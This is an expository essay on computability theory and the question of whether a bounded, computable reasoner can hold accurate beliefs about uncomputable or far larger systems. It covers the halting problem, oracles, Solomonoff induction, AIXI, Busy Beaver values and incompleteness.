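# Whether a computable agent can reason about uncomputable or much larger agents

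## The question and the concepts it needs

A bounded reasoner is a reasoning program with limited memory and time. It cannot simulate a system larger than itself, and there are systems that no program of any size can reproduce. The question is whether it can still hold accurate general beliefs about both kinds of system, as mathematicians seem to do when they prove theorems about infinite sets. People are bounded reasoners too, at least if the brain does nothing that a program could not do, so the answer bears on human knowledge as much as on machines.

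The question depends on the difference between two kinds of claim about a system. One is a claim about what the system will do in a given case, such as what a certain program will print when it starts from the number 17. The other is a generalisation, which covers all or most of the system's behaviour without fixing what it does in each case. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, illustrates the difference. It is an endless grid of black and white cells, and at each tick every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example because the grid can run any program, given the right starting pattern. To learn the colour of one cell a billion ticks from now, there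 may be no better way than to work through the billion ticks. But even someone who can't predict any particular cell can be certain that, whatever the pattern, a cell's colour after k ticks depends only on cells within k steps of it, because influence spreads by at most one cell per tick.

### Too large, or uncomputable

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. A system is computable if some program that always finishes can produce its behaviour. A system can exceed a reasoner by being computable but too large for the reasoner to run, or by being uncomputable. The question has different answers in these two cases.

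Size alone limits what an observer can work out about a machine in practice, but not in principle. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. An observer with enough time and memory could therefore always find out which. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number more than 300,000 digits long, so the observer would have to be impossibly large.

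*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that lives inside the world it thinks about, introduces this gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, so she is smaller than it and has no room for a detailed model of it. Giving Emmy more memory would not close the gap, since the memory would also be part of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues formalize this idea by treating an agent as a finite patch of an unbounded computation, such as the Game of Life. The surrounding computation always has more capacity than any agent inside it. According to *Embedded Agency*, a small agent might still know the true physics of its world and the exact starting conditions, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them.

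An uncomputable system has no such program to know. In one sense, uncomputable systems are the normal case. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers a player who chooses 0 or 1 on every turn and observes nothing. A fixed strategy for this player is an infinite string of zeros and ones. There are as many such strings as real numbers, which is too many to fit in a numbered list. Programs are finite texts, so they do fit in one, and almost every strategy therefore has no program. This gives no reason to think that any physical agent follows an uncomputable strategy. *Embedded Agency* uses the uncomputable world mainly as an illustration. Its central objection is that the best theories of rational agents describe only agents far bigger than the world they have to learn about.

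### The halting problem

The best-known uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Many instances are easy. A program that only prints one word will stop, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will not. Other instances are equivalent to unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, suppose a program tests the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

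*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the usual proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program exists, and call it H. It always finishes and correctly answers yes or no. We can then use H to build a new program, q, which takes the text of any program p as input. First q runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, q enters an endless loop, and if the answer is no, q stops.

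Now suppose q runs on its own text. If q halts, H must have answered no, and since H is always right, q does not halt. If q runs for ever, H must have answered yes, and so q halts. Either way there is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a given method predicts for it.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks tend to credit with proving the halting problem undecidable, contains neither the term "halting problem" nor the self-referential proof, as Hamkins and Nenu point out. Turing meant his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential proof in a 1952 book, and the name comes from Martin Davis, whose own book followed in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved closely related problems unsolvable and supplied nearly all the ideas.

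The proof rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, but it does not identify any particular program for which the answer is unknowable. Engineers have software that automatically proves that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. This is consistent with the proof because the software handles many programs but returns no answer for others.

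Logicians measure how far a task is beyond ordinary programs by asking what imagined device, called an oracle, a program would need to solve it. A halting oracle answers every instance of the halting problem correctly. A program with access to one could solve many problems that ordinary programs cannot, but programs with a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, and the same proof shows that they cannot solve it. Solving that problem takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. The central problem in Turing's paper, whether a program goes on printing digits for ever, is strictly harder than the halting problem, so a halting oracle is not enough to solve it.

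### Getting there without knowing it

A program can handle the halting problem in a weaker sense if it can change its answer. It runs the given program, answers "does not halt" while that program is still running, and switches to "halts" if the given program stops. This procedure changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct, but it gives no sign of whether "does not halt" is final. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, by the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), studies procedures of this kind, which may revise a yes or a no any finite number of times. A person who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but cannot in general be sure that there won't be another.

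A quantity is now called limit-computable if a program's successive guesses settle on the right value, without a signal that they have settled. Putnam proved that the yes-or-no questions a program can answer this way are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can decide. An ordinary program can therefore eventually reach every answer such an oracle could provide, but without knowing when it has done so. If a program could always calculate in advance how long to wait, the halting problem would be solvable. Wyeth and colleagues explain the difference in terms of precision. Anyone computing pi can choose in advance how many digits to get right, whereas an approximation to a merely limit-computable number gets as close as one likes, but its current error is unknown.

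### Complexity and probability

Some of the arguments about larger systems need a measure of how much there is to know about an object. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a Python program of sixteen characters, or 128 bits, can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since the best available program just contains the record and prints it. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records and fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than twenty bits. The exact figures depend on the programming language, but Lewandowski and colleagues note that changing the language shifts the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount.

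No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. The obvious method is to run all the shorter programs and check whether any of them prints the object, but some of those programs never stop. Running them in parallel gives an estimate that falls whenever a shorter program prints the object and eventually reaches the true value, so Kolmogorov complexity is limit-computable.

Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a theory of prediction in the 1960s. Take a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. The universal prior assigns to a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write it as

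M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of the program p and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. The million zeros get a probability of at least about 2^−128, and a typical record of a million flips gets something in the region of 2^−1,000,000. Solomonoff's prior therefore favours regularity of every kind a program can express, and it comes with a guarantee on its prediction errors that makes it the usual ideal of learning from data.

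The universal prior M is also uncomputable in every version. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) distinguishes two degrees of uncomputability. A program can approach M(x) from below as it runs. But a prediction is the probability of the next symbol given the earlier ones, which is a ratio of two such values. That ratio can rise or fall while both values are still growing, so predictions from the universal prior are only limit-computable.

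Chaitin's constant, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a program generated by coin flips halts. For this probability to be well defined, the programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. The constant is then the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that halt, where |p| is the length of p in bits. Someone who knew its first n binary digits could work out which programs of at most n bits halt. They would run all programs side by side, adding 2^−|p| to a total each time one halted, until the total reached the number given by those n digits. Any program of at most n bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total above the constant. The first thousand digits would therefore settle the halting problem for every program of up to a thousand bits, very possibly including one that halts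 only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. No program can print the constant's digits one after another forever, yet its definition fits on one line and the proof that it lies between 0 and 1 is only a little longer.

### Formal systems and AIXI

A finite reasoner reaches claims about infinitely many cases mainly by proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. This requirement goes back to David Hilbert, who wanted a "mechanical procedure" for deciding whether a proof obeys the rules, as Chaitin recounts in his lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*. Turing took the phrase literally and described the machine. Because checking is mechanical, a program can also list every theorem of the system by going through all possible texts in order and recording what each valid proof proves.

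The standard example of an uncomputable agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised as a theoretical limit of machine intelligence. AIXI weighs all computable environments by a version of the universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as optimal for all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, because AIXI is uncomputable, the worlds it considers do not include any that contain AIXI.

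Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI as Hutter defined it is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and sometimes no finite calculation can confirm the tie. Two small changes to the definition produce an agent that is limit-computable, which means a program can approach it. The new agent may choose any action within a small margin of the best, and it values an endless future in a slightly different way.

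### When a belief counts as accurate

A belief about a larger system can be judged by whether it is true, whether it predicts well, and whether it leads to good decisions. Good decisions can require less than truth or accurate prediction, or much more. For example, someone who believes the digits of pi are rolls of a fair ten-sided die is wrong, because a short program produces every digit. Judging by the digits computed so far, they will still predict the share of sevens in the next million digits very well. Whether the belief is useful depends on which bets they are offered. It is good enough for bets on the share of sevens, but ruinous for bets on single digits against an opponent who has the program.

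*Embedded Agency* describes the same separation in a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to a set of candidate worlds and updates them as evidence arrives. If the true world is not among the candidates, the reasoner can still predict nearly as well as the best candidate. But its probabilities may oscillate forever, its estimate of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causes wrong. Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions here, because the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true world is among the candidates. So someone who answers the question yes with prediction in mind may not disagree with someone who answers no with truth in mind.

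Two arguments suggest that a computable agent can reason about uncomputable or much larger agents. Mathematicians already reason correctly about uncomputable objects, using finitely many axioms and proofs that a program can check. And a method of prediction requires only the reasoner to be computable, so it can do well in an uncomputable world as long as some program predicts that world well. Two other arguments point to limits. A reasoner that spreads its belief over computable worlds alone assigns some possible worlds a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. And a small predictor faces proven limits on what it can learn or prove, some of which hold even when the system it is reasoning about is computable.

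## How finite axioms describe uncomputable objects

Mathematicians have finite brains and write finite proofs, yet they know a good deal about objects that no program can produce. In the argument from mathematical practice, this is evidence that any bounded reasoner could know as much. Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the counting numbers) and ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory) are formal systems whose axioms fit on a page, so a program can check their proofs and list all their theorems. A program can therefore find every proof that a mathematician can write in such a system, however the mathematician came up with it.

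A computable agent can prove theorems about things it could never compute or check one by one. A proof of a few lines shows that there is no largest prime, which is a claim about infinitely many numbers. The proof that no program solves the halting problem covers every possible program. Such examples are most convincing when the object is uncomputable and the proof is short enough to follow in full.

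### What a halting oracle cannot do

Programs with a halting oracle cannot solve their own halting problem, and the proof is nearly the same as the one for ordinary programs. An oracle program is an ordinary program with one extra instruction, which uses the oracle to determine whether a given ordinary program halts on a given input. Oracle programs are still finite texts, although no ordinary computer could run all of them.

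Suppose some oracle program H could determine, for every oracle program p and every input, whether p halts on that input. As before, we can then build a program q that reads the text of p, halts if H outputs that p runs forever on its own text, and runs forever if H outputs that p halts. The only difference is that q passes H's queries to the oracle. Since q contains only H and a few ordinary instructions, it is also an oracle program, so H must output an answer for q running on its own text. That answer is wrong because q does the opposite, so H cannot exist.

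The argument does not depend on which answers the oracle gives, so it works unchanged for stronger oracles. Logicians say that it relativises. Anyone who follows it can generalise correctly about an endless series of increasingly powerful devices without being able to predict the output of any of them.

Programs have already checked reasoning of this kind. *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (Forster, Kirst and Mück, 2023) develops a theory of oracle programs in Coq, software that verifies proofs. The paper models an oracle program as a tree in which, at each point, the program queries the oracle, returns its output or runs forever, depending only on its input and the answers so far. A computation that finishes has therefore made finitely many queries, and any other oracle that gives the same answers to those queries would lead to the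 same output. Coq is an ordinary program, but the theorems it checked also hold for uncomputable oracles.

### A function that outgrows every program

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute. It is defined using Turing machines with n states and an endless tape of zeros and ones. For each state and each symbol under the machine's head, a table specifies either that the machine halts or what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros.

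There are (4n + 1)^(2n) such machines, or 6,561 for n = 2. Some of them run forever. BB(n) is the longest running time among those that halt, and BB(2) is 6. This definition is clear for every n, even though it gives no general method for telling which machines halt.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), gives a short proof that BB outgrows every computable function. Take any computable function f, and a machine that computes f(n) when the number n is already on its tape. For a particular n, build a larger machine that starts on a tape of zeros, writes n in binary, computes f(n), and then idles for more than f(n) steps before halting. The parts that compute and idle need some fixed number of states, c. Writing n takes a number of states proportional to its binary digits, or k log n for some constant k. Since the larger machine halts after more than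 f(n) steps,

BB(c + k log n) > f(n).

Once n is large enough, c + k log n is smaller than n. BB increases with n, so BB(n) > f(n) for all such n. For example, if c were 500 and each binary digit required one state, a machine with about 510 states would run for more than f(1,000) steps, and BB(1,000) would be larger still.

This proof covers every computable function. It also relativises, so if the machines can consult a halting oracle, the corresponding function outgrows every function computable with that oracle. Aaronson gives another reason why BB is uncomputable. Anyone who knew BB(n), or any larger number, could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt.

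### The fifth value and the sixth

No program computes the entire busy beaver function, BB, but people can find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so BB(5) is at least that large. To show that it is no larger, someone had to prove that every five-state machine that runs longer than this runs forever. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

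*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved that value. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but an enumeration that skips redundant ones left 181,385,789 to examine. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in some large family halt. Almost all of the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the machine's starting configuration and every configuration that follows in one step from a member of the set, but no configuration in which the machine halts. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.

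Suppose a machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state B, and we can check that it never enters state B except on a 1. Then we know, without following its run, that it never halts. This conclusion is a generalisation because it covers infinitely many steps without specifying what is on the tape at any of them.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far too many to simulate one at a time. Coq checked the whole proof, including the claim that the enumeration had missed no machine. Brady's 1983 proof for four states had relied partly on his studying printouts of the last unresolved machines until he was satisfied that none would ever stop.

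Nobody knows the sixth value. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, which a contributor known as mxdys established in June 2025. In this notation, 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a third tower of about eight tens. Even the 2022 bound had more digits than there are atoms in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

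At the end of October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent machines as one. Antihydra is one of the difficult ones. Whether it halts depends on a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, which claims that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it.

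Larger machines can encode famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues report that a 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that a 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and said that the AI system Claude had helped him. Two organisations say they have verified the proof, according to UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI*. The Hungarian report *Történelmi pillanat* (Portfolio, 2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it on his own computer and expects mathematicians to need years to study it. If the proof stands, the 744-state machine never halts, which could not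 have been shown by running it.

### Physical laws that no program follows exactly

A participant in an online forum extended the argument to physics, arguing that Newton's laws are not computable but can be stated in ZFC. A computable agent that reasons in ZFC could derive the conservation of energy from them and use it to calculate certain things.

The derivation is short. Suppose a body of mass m moves along a line with position x, velocity v and acceleration a, under a force F = −V′(x), where V is its potential energy. Its total energy is E = ½mv² + V(x), which changes at the rate

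dE/dt = mva + V′(x)v = v(ma − F).

This is zero, because F = ma by Newton's second law. The result holds for every starting position, including the great majority whose digits no program can produce. It also removes the need to trace the motion. If a bead starts from rest and slides without friction down a wire from height h, its speed at the bottom is √(2gh) whatever the shape of the wire, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

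Newton's laws, however, are a mild example of uncomputability. A program can usually approximate the motion as closely as anyone likes if it has the starting position to enough digits. No program can approximate the Busy Beaver function this way, since none can compute even an upper bound for all its values. Newton's laws are therefore better evidence about systems that are too detailed to simulate than about halting oracles.

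### What the axioms leave unproved

Axioms settle many questions about uncomputable objects, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that they cannot settle all of them. The halting problem shows why. Suppose a formal system had only true theorems and could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. We could then decide whether any given program halts by running it while listing the system's theorems. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for every formal system with only true theorems, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever. Chaitin later found a similar gap for statements about Kolmogorov complexity.

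For example, let C be a program that searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. C runs forever if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof in Peano arithmetic shows that C runs forever, unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

If we add the claim "C halts" to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the enlarged system is still consistent, even though the claim is false. A contradiction would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that C never halts, and no such proof exists.

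A reasoner that used the enlarged system would therefore never contradict itself, and it would be right about every step of the program. For any given number of steps, it could prove that C has not halted by then, because this takes only a finite calculation. It would still believe that C eventually halts, without ever being able to say when. It would also have false beliefs about uncomputable objects. It would expect a halting oracle to answer yes when asked about C, and if C has n states, it would believe that BB(n) is larger than any number it can write down.

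No calculation could expose this mistake, since the reasoner can always suppose that C needs more time. Running a program for long enough would, however, refute a false belief that it never halts. A consistent reasoner can therefore still be wrong, so the argument from mathematical practice depends on the assumption that the axioms are true.

Most mathematicians are willing to assume that Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the familiar operation of counting, is consistent. They can also prove this in ZFC, which settles the question about C. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will run forever.

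Such programs are surprisingly small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. Its construction relied on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record fell to 432 states in August 2025 and to 215 on 21 October 2026. For each of the last three improvements, AI systems helped find the machine or write a proof that a computer can check.

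The 215-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. A theorem by Joseph Shoenfield implies that ZF and ZFC can prove exactly the same machines never halt. If the axioms prove no falsehoods about arithmetic, they cannot determine BB(n) for any n of 215 or more. If they could, one could use them to prove whether the machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215, and Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

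New axioms could settle more values, but there is no systematic way to find the right ones. Aaronson points out that if there were, the Busy Beaver function (BB) would be computable. This does not undermine existing theorems. BB outgrows every computable function regardless of how many of its values anyone can determine. But a reasoner with a fixed set of axioms also cannot prove some true generalisations. The statement that C never halts is one, since it covers every step of an endless run.

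### Which oracle the axioms describe

A reader may accept all of these theorems and still doubt that they are about the halting oracle in particular. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, so its statements can refer to all numbers but not to all sets of numbers. A model of a theory is any structure in which its axioms are true, and every consistent first-order theory has at least one. Peano arithmetic together with "C halts" is consistent, so it has a model.

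In that model, some object counts as the step at which C halts. It has to be a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary number, because the theory rules out 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number individually. All the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true in this model. A halting oracle in it answers yes about C and the intended oracle answers no, but both satisfy the axioms.

Adding true first-order axioms cannot eliminate every nonstandard model. Suppose a reasoner had every true first-order statement about numbers as an axiom, and we added a new name, w, with the statements w > 0, w > 1, w > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these additions, and every finite set of them is true of some ordinary number. The complete list is therefore consistent and has a model, in which w names a nonstandard number. The oracle in this model answers correctly about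 every ordinary program, but the model also contains "programs" of nonstandard length.

One reply is to use second-order logic, which can also refer to all sets of numbers. Under its principle of induction, any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. In a nonstandard model, the ordinary numbers form a set that meets both conditions but leaves out the nonstandard numbers, so the model violates the principle. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all structures satisfying axioms of this kind have the same form. Second-order axioms therefore single out the intended numbers, and with them the intended oracle.

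The difficulty is what the reasoner means by "all sets". No rules that a program can check yield every truth of second-order logic. Such rules also allow Henkin interpretations, in which "all sets" covers only some sets, and the set that would have excluded the nonstandard numbers may be missing. To rule out these interpretations, the reasoner must already have a definite idea of all the sets there are, which seems harder to get than a definite idea of the numbers.

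*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an online discussion, describes a similar difficulty with an imagined device even more powerful than a halting oracle. The device prints "true" when a sentence holds in every set that a background universe of sets provides. Suppose the sentence is "the axioms of set theory are false". If the universe is one of the smallest that satisfy those axioms, it contains no set in which they hold, and the device prints "true". A larger universe may contain such a set, in which case the device prints "false". The device's description therefore does not determine its output unless something else determines the universe.

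Another reply relies only on arithmetic. A program either halts after some finite number of steps or does not, and our choice of axioms does not affect which. It is hard to state a doubt about this without assuming that "finite" has a definite meaning. A proof is a finite text, and a system is consistent if no finite text proves a contradiction in it. If "finite" had no definite meaning, neither would the claim that "C halts" is consistent with Peano arithmetic, which the first nonstandard model depended on.

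Aaronson takes a position of this kind, regarding every Busy Beaver number as well defined, including those that current axioms cannot settle. He extends this view to the corresponding functions for machines with halting oracles, but not to sequences whose values might depend on the axiom of choice or other disputed claims about infinite sets. For this reason, he rejects a sequence that someone else defined using second-order logic. A slide from a talk by Aaronson (2020) raises the idea of a Busy Beaver argument for arithmetical Platonism, the view that numbers exist independently of us, though with a question mark.

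The appeal to arithmetic seems to show that the sceptic needs the same concept of finiteness as everyone else, but it does not explain how a finite reasoner could have acquired that concept from finitely many examples and rules. This puzzle applies to people as well, so programs are no worse off than mathematicians unless people have some access to the numbers that no program could have.

The puzzle may also matter less than it seems for holding accurate beliefs. A theorem is true in every model of the axioms it follows from. So if the intended numbers satisfy Peano arithmetic, everything Peano arithmetic proves about halting oracles is true of the intended oracle, even if it is also true of others. A statement can be true in one model and false in another only if the axioms neither prove nor refute it, as with "C halts". Nonstandard models therefore won't lead a reasoner into error if it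 asserts only what it can prove from true axioms.

A more practical weakness of the argument is that mathematicians define the objects they study. A halting oracle answers every instance of the halting problem correctly by definition, and the theorems follow from that definition. No definition guarantees how a much larger agent in the world behaves, so before a bounded reasoner can prove anything about the agent, it must learn from the agent's behaviour which general claims about it are true.

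## The argument that only the reasoner has to be computable

Learning from an agent's behaviour means predicting later observations from earlier ones, and the usual ideal for this is Solomonoff's universal prior, a weighted mixture of programs. The argument that only the reasoner has to be computable rests on interpreting each program as a method of prediction rather than a possible world. Under this interpretation, using the prior doesn't require assuming that a program generates the data, which would be false for an uncomputable agent. A program can still predict such an agent well without being able to reproduce it.

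For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and every flip is truly random. An endless record of the flips is almost certainly uncomputable. But the best possible forecast before each flip is a 70% chance of heads, and a one-line program can make that forecast.

This reading, which treats the programs in the mixture as methods of prediction, also relies on a weaker claim about computation. It needs only Turing's claim that his machines can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically, because every systematic way of making predictions is then one of the programs in the mixture. Treating the programs as possible worlds requires the stronger claim, which people often confuse with Turing's, that programs can reproduce every process in nature.

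### Prediction and compression

A common way to compare prediction methods is by their logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the method gave to what actually happened. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%. If a predictor D gives a whole string x the probability D(x), its total loss on x is −log₂ D(x).

This loss is also within two bits of the length to which D could losslessly compress x. The compression assigns each string its own interval between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the string's probability.

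For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, strings that begin with heads get the stretch from 0 to 0.7, and strings that begin with tails get the rest. Each later flip divides the current stretch in the same proportions, so heads, heads, tails gets the stretch from 0.343 to 0.49. Its length is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the loss is about 2.8 bits. The binary digits 0110 identify this stretch, since every number that begins 0.0110 in binary lies inside it. A decoder that knows D can repeat the divisions and read off the three flips.

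Four bits is more than the three needed to store the flips directly, but the overhead does not grow with the number of flips. This coin takes 0.88 bits per flip on average, so a million flips fit into about 881,000 bits. We can also turn any lossless code into a predictor, provided no codeword is the beginning of another, by assigning probability 2^−L to each string whose codeword has L bits.

### The guarantee

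The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply its program. Let D be any computable predictor, and let K(D) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, including the decoder just described. The flips begin with this program with probability 2^−K(D). If they do, the machine treats the remaining flips as a compressed file and decodes it using D. Those flips pick out a random point between 0 and 1, which falls in the stretch belonging to x with probability D(x). Other programs may also produce x, so

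M(x) ≥ 2^−K(D) · D(x).

Taking logarithms shows that the universal prior's loss on x is at most D's loss plus K(D). If K(D) is 1,000 bits, about as much as a 125-character line of text, then the universal prior never loses more than about 1,000 bits more than D. Over a million observations, the extra loss averages at most about 0.001 bits per observation. However, all of it may come early, so the bound guarantees little over the first thousand yes-or-no observations.

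The inequality holds for every string x, wherever it came from, even if an all-powerful opponent chose it. If the opponent always picks whichever symbol, 0 or 1, the universal prior makes less likely, the prior loses at least 1 bit per symbol. A predictor that always gives each symbol a 50% chance loses exactly 1 bit per symbol, and its program is very short, so the prior does hardly any worse. Other computable predictors also do badly on this string. After a million symbols, a predictor with a K(D) of 1,000 bits must have lost at least 999,000 bits, because the prior has lost at least 1,000,000 and can lose at most 1,000 more than the predictor.

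*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) cites this guarantee as one reason to treat the universal prior as a formal model of good prediction, even though the prior is uncomputable.

The guarantee can be surprisingly strong for uncomputable data. One example is a halting oracle's answers for the first million programs on some fixed list. Anyone who knows how many of these programs halt can work out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, because the rest never will. The number takes only 20 bits to write down, so a program of 20 bits plus a modest overhead prints all million answers, and the universal prior's total loss on them is at most the length of that program. For a billion answers, the 20 bits become 30. The loss per answer therefore shrinks towards zero, even though no program prints the infinite sequence. This is relevant to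 stories such as Wei Dai's, in which aliens offer a box that they claim is a halting oracle.

### The orb that emits Chaitin's constant

Chaitin's constant contains the same information as the oracle's answers but without the redundancy. Its first n binary digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Someone with those digits could run all the halting programs, collect their outputs and print a string that is not among them, which therefore has a complexity of more than n bits. The digits must then contain nearly n bits of information, and no computable predictor can beat coin flipping on them by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence continues.

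An online dialogue uses this sequence to compare Alice, who reasons with the universal prior, and Bob, an ordinary human. Bob says he has found an orb floating in the solar system that emits the digits of Chaitin's constant. He has calculated the first two digits, and they match the orb's. Alice replies that a one-in-a-hundred coincidence is a surprise of only about six and a half bits. Bob claims that he can now predict the orb's digits and she can't, but he has no answer when she asks how a human would predict an uncomputable sequence. If he is right about the orb, its digits will look random to him too, so Alice can predict them as well as he can by treating them as random.

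Bob then uses his theory to calculate from the orb's digits which theorems mathematicians will prove, and the mathematicians later prove them. But Alice has noticed that the digits can be used this way. Some of the programs in her mixture take the digits as input and use them to predict other things.

A computable method can use the orb's uncomputable digits because it receives them as data. An ordinary program can extract halting answers from Chaitin's constant if it is given the digits as input. A program in Alice's mixture can therefore assign equal probability to 0 and 1 for each new digit from the orb and still use the digits it has already seen. It works like a program with an oracle, except that it has to wait for the answers.

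One commenter doubted that the universal prior could learn such a connection, because it might treat the orb's past usefulness as a coincidence and assign no predictive value to its further digits. The dialogue's author replied that a program that exploits the orb is easy to design, so the guarantee means Alice needs only finite evidence to catch up with it. The commenter still struggled to think of cases where a halting oracle would help predict physical events, since nobody runs a program forever. They settled on a simpler example with two orbs that emit the same digits.

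Suppose each orb emits one binary digit per round, the second just after the first. A method that ignores the connection loses 2 bits per round. A method that assigns even odds to the first orb's digit and then copies that digit as its prediction for the second loses 1 bit per round. If the copying program takes 200 bits to write, the universal prior loses at most n + 200 bits in n rounds, while the method that ignores the connection loses 2n. After 200 rounds, the prior's total loss is always lower. It has learned a relationship between two uncomputable sequences, though it still cannot predict either sequence alone.

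The dialogue is less convincing about what Alice believes. She admits that none of her hypotheses predicts in advance that the orb will emit Chaitin's constant, and says that Bob's doesn't either, since he doesn't know the digits. She says that whether one of her programs assumes the orb emits the constant is a matter of interpretation, since the code has no comments. Another commenter objected that a human can say "suppose the world is uncomputable", whereas machine instructions only do things like add one to a register. The objection doesn't affect Alice's predictions, but it matters if accuracy means truth. Bob can state a true generalisation about the orb and draw consequences from it. Alice's mixture of programs predicts equally well, but nothing in it has to correspond to his generalisation.

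### A guarantee relative to other methods

Commenters also pointed out that the guarantee is only relative. It limits how much worse the universal prior can do than other computable methods, but if all those methods are useless, so is the prior. The prior will lose about 1 bit on every binary digit of a single orb forever. An agent whose choices looked like those digits would be just as unpredictable, and the guarantee does not establish how many of the uncomputable or very large agents that might exist are like this.

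This is a fair description of the result, but most of the argument still holds. A bounded reasoner can use only computable methods, so even if none of them works on some agent, the reasoner loses nothing by leaving uncomputable methods out of its mixture.

Another objection is that if the world is not computable, human reasoning might not be either. We learn about minds and the rest of nature from the same evidence, so someone who doubts that nature is computable may have to doubt that brains are computable as well. If some people did have uncomputable intuitions, Alice could use their statements as signals once she heard them, as she does with the orb. She would still be at a disadvantage if she had to make predictions before they spoke.

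### The ideal predictor is uncomputable

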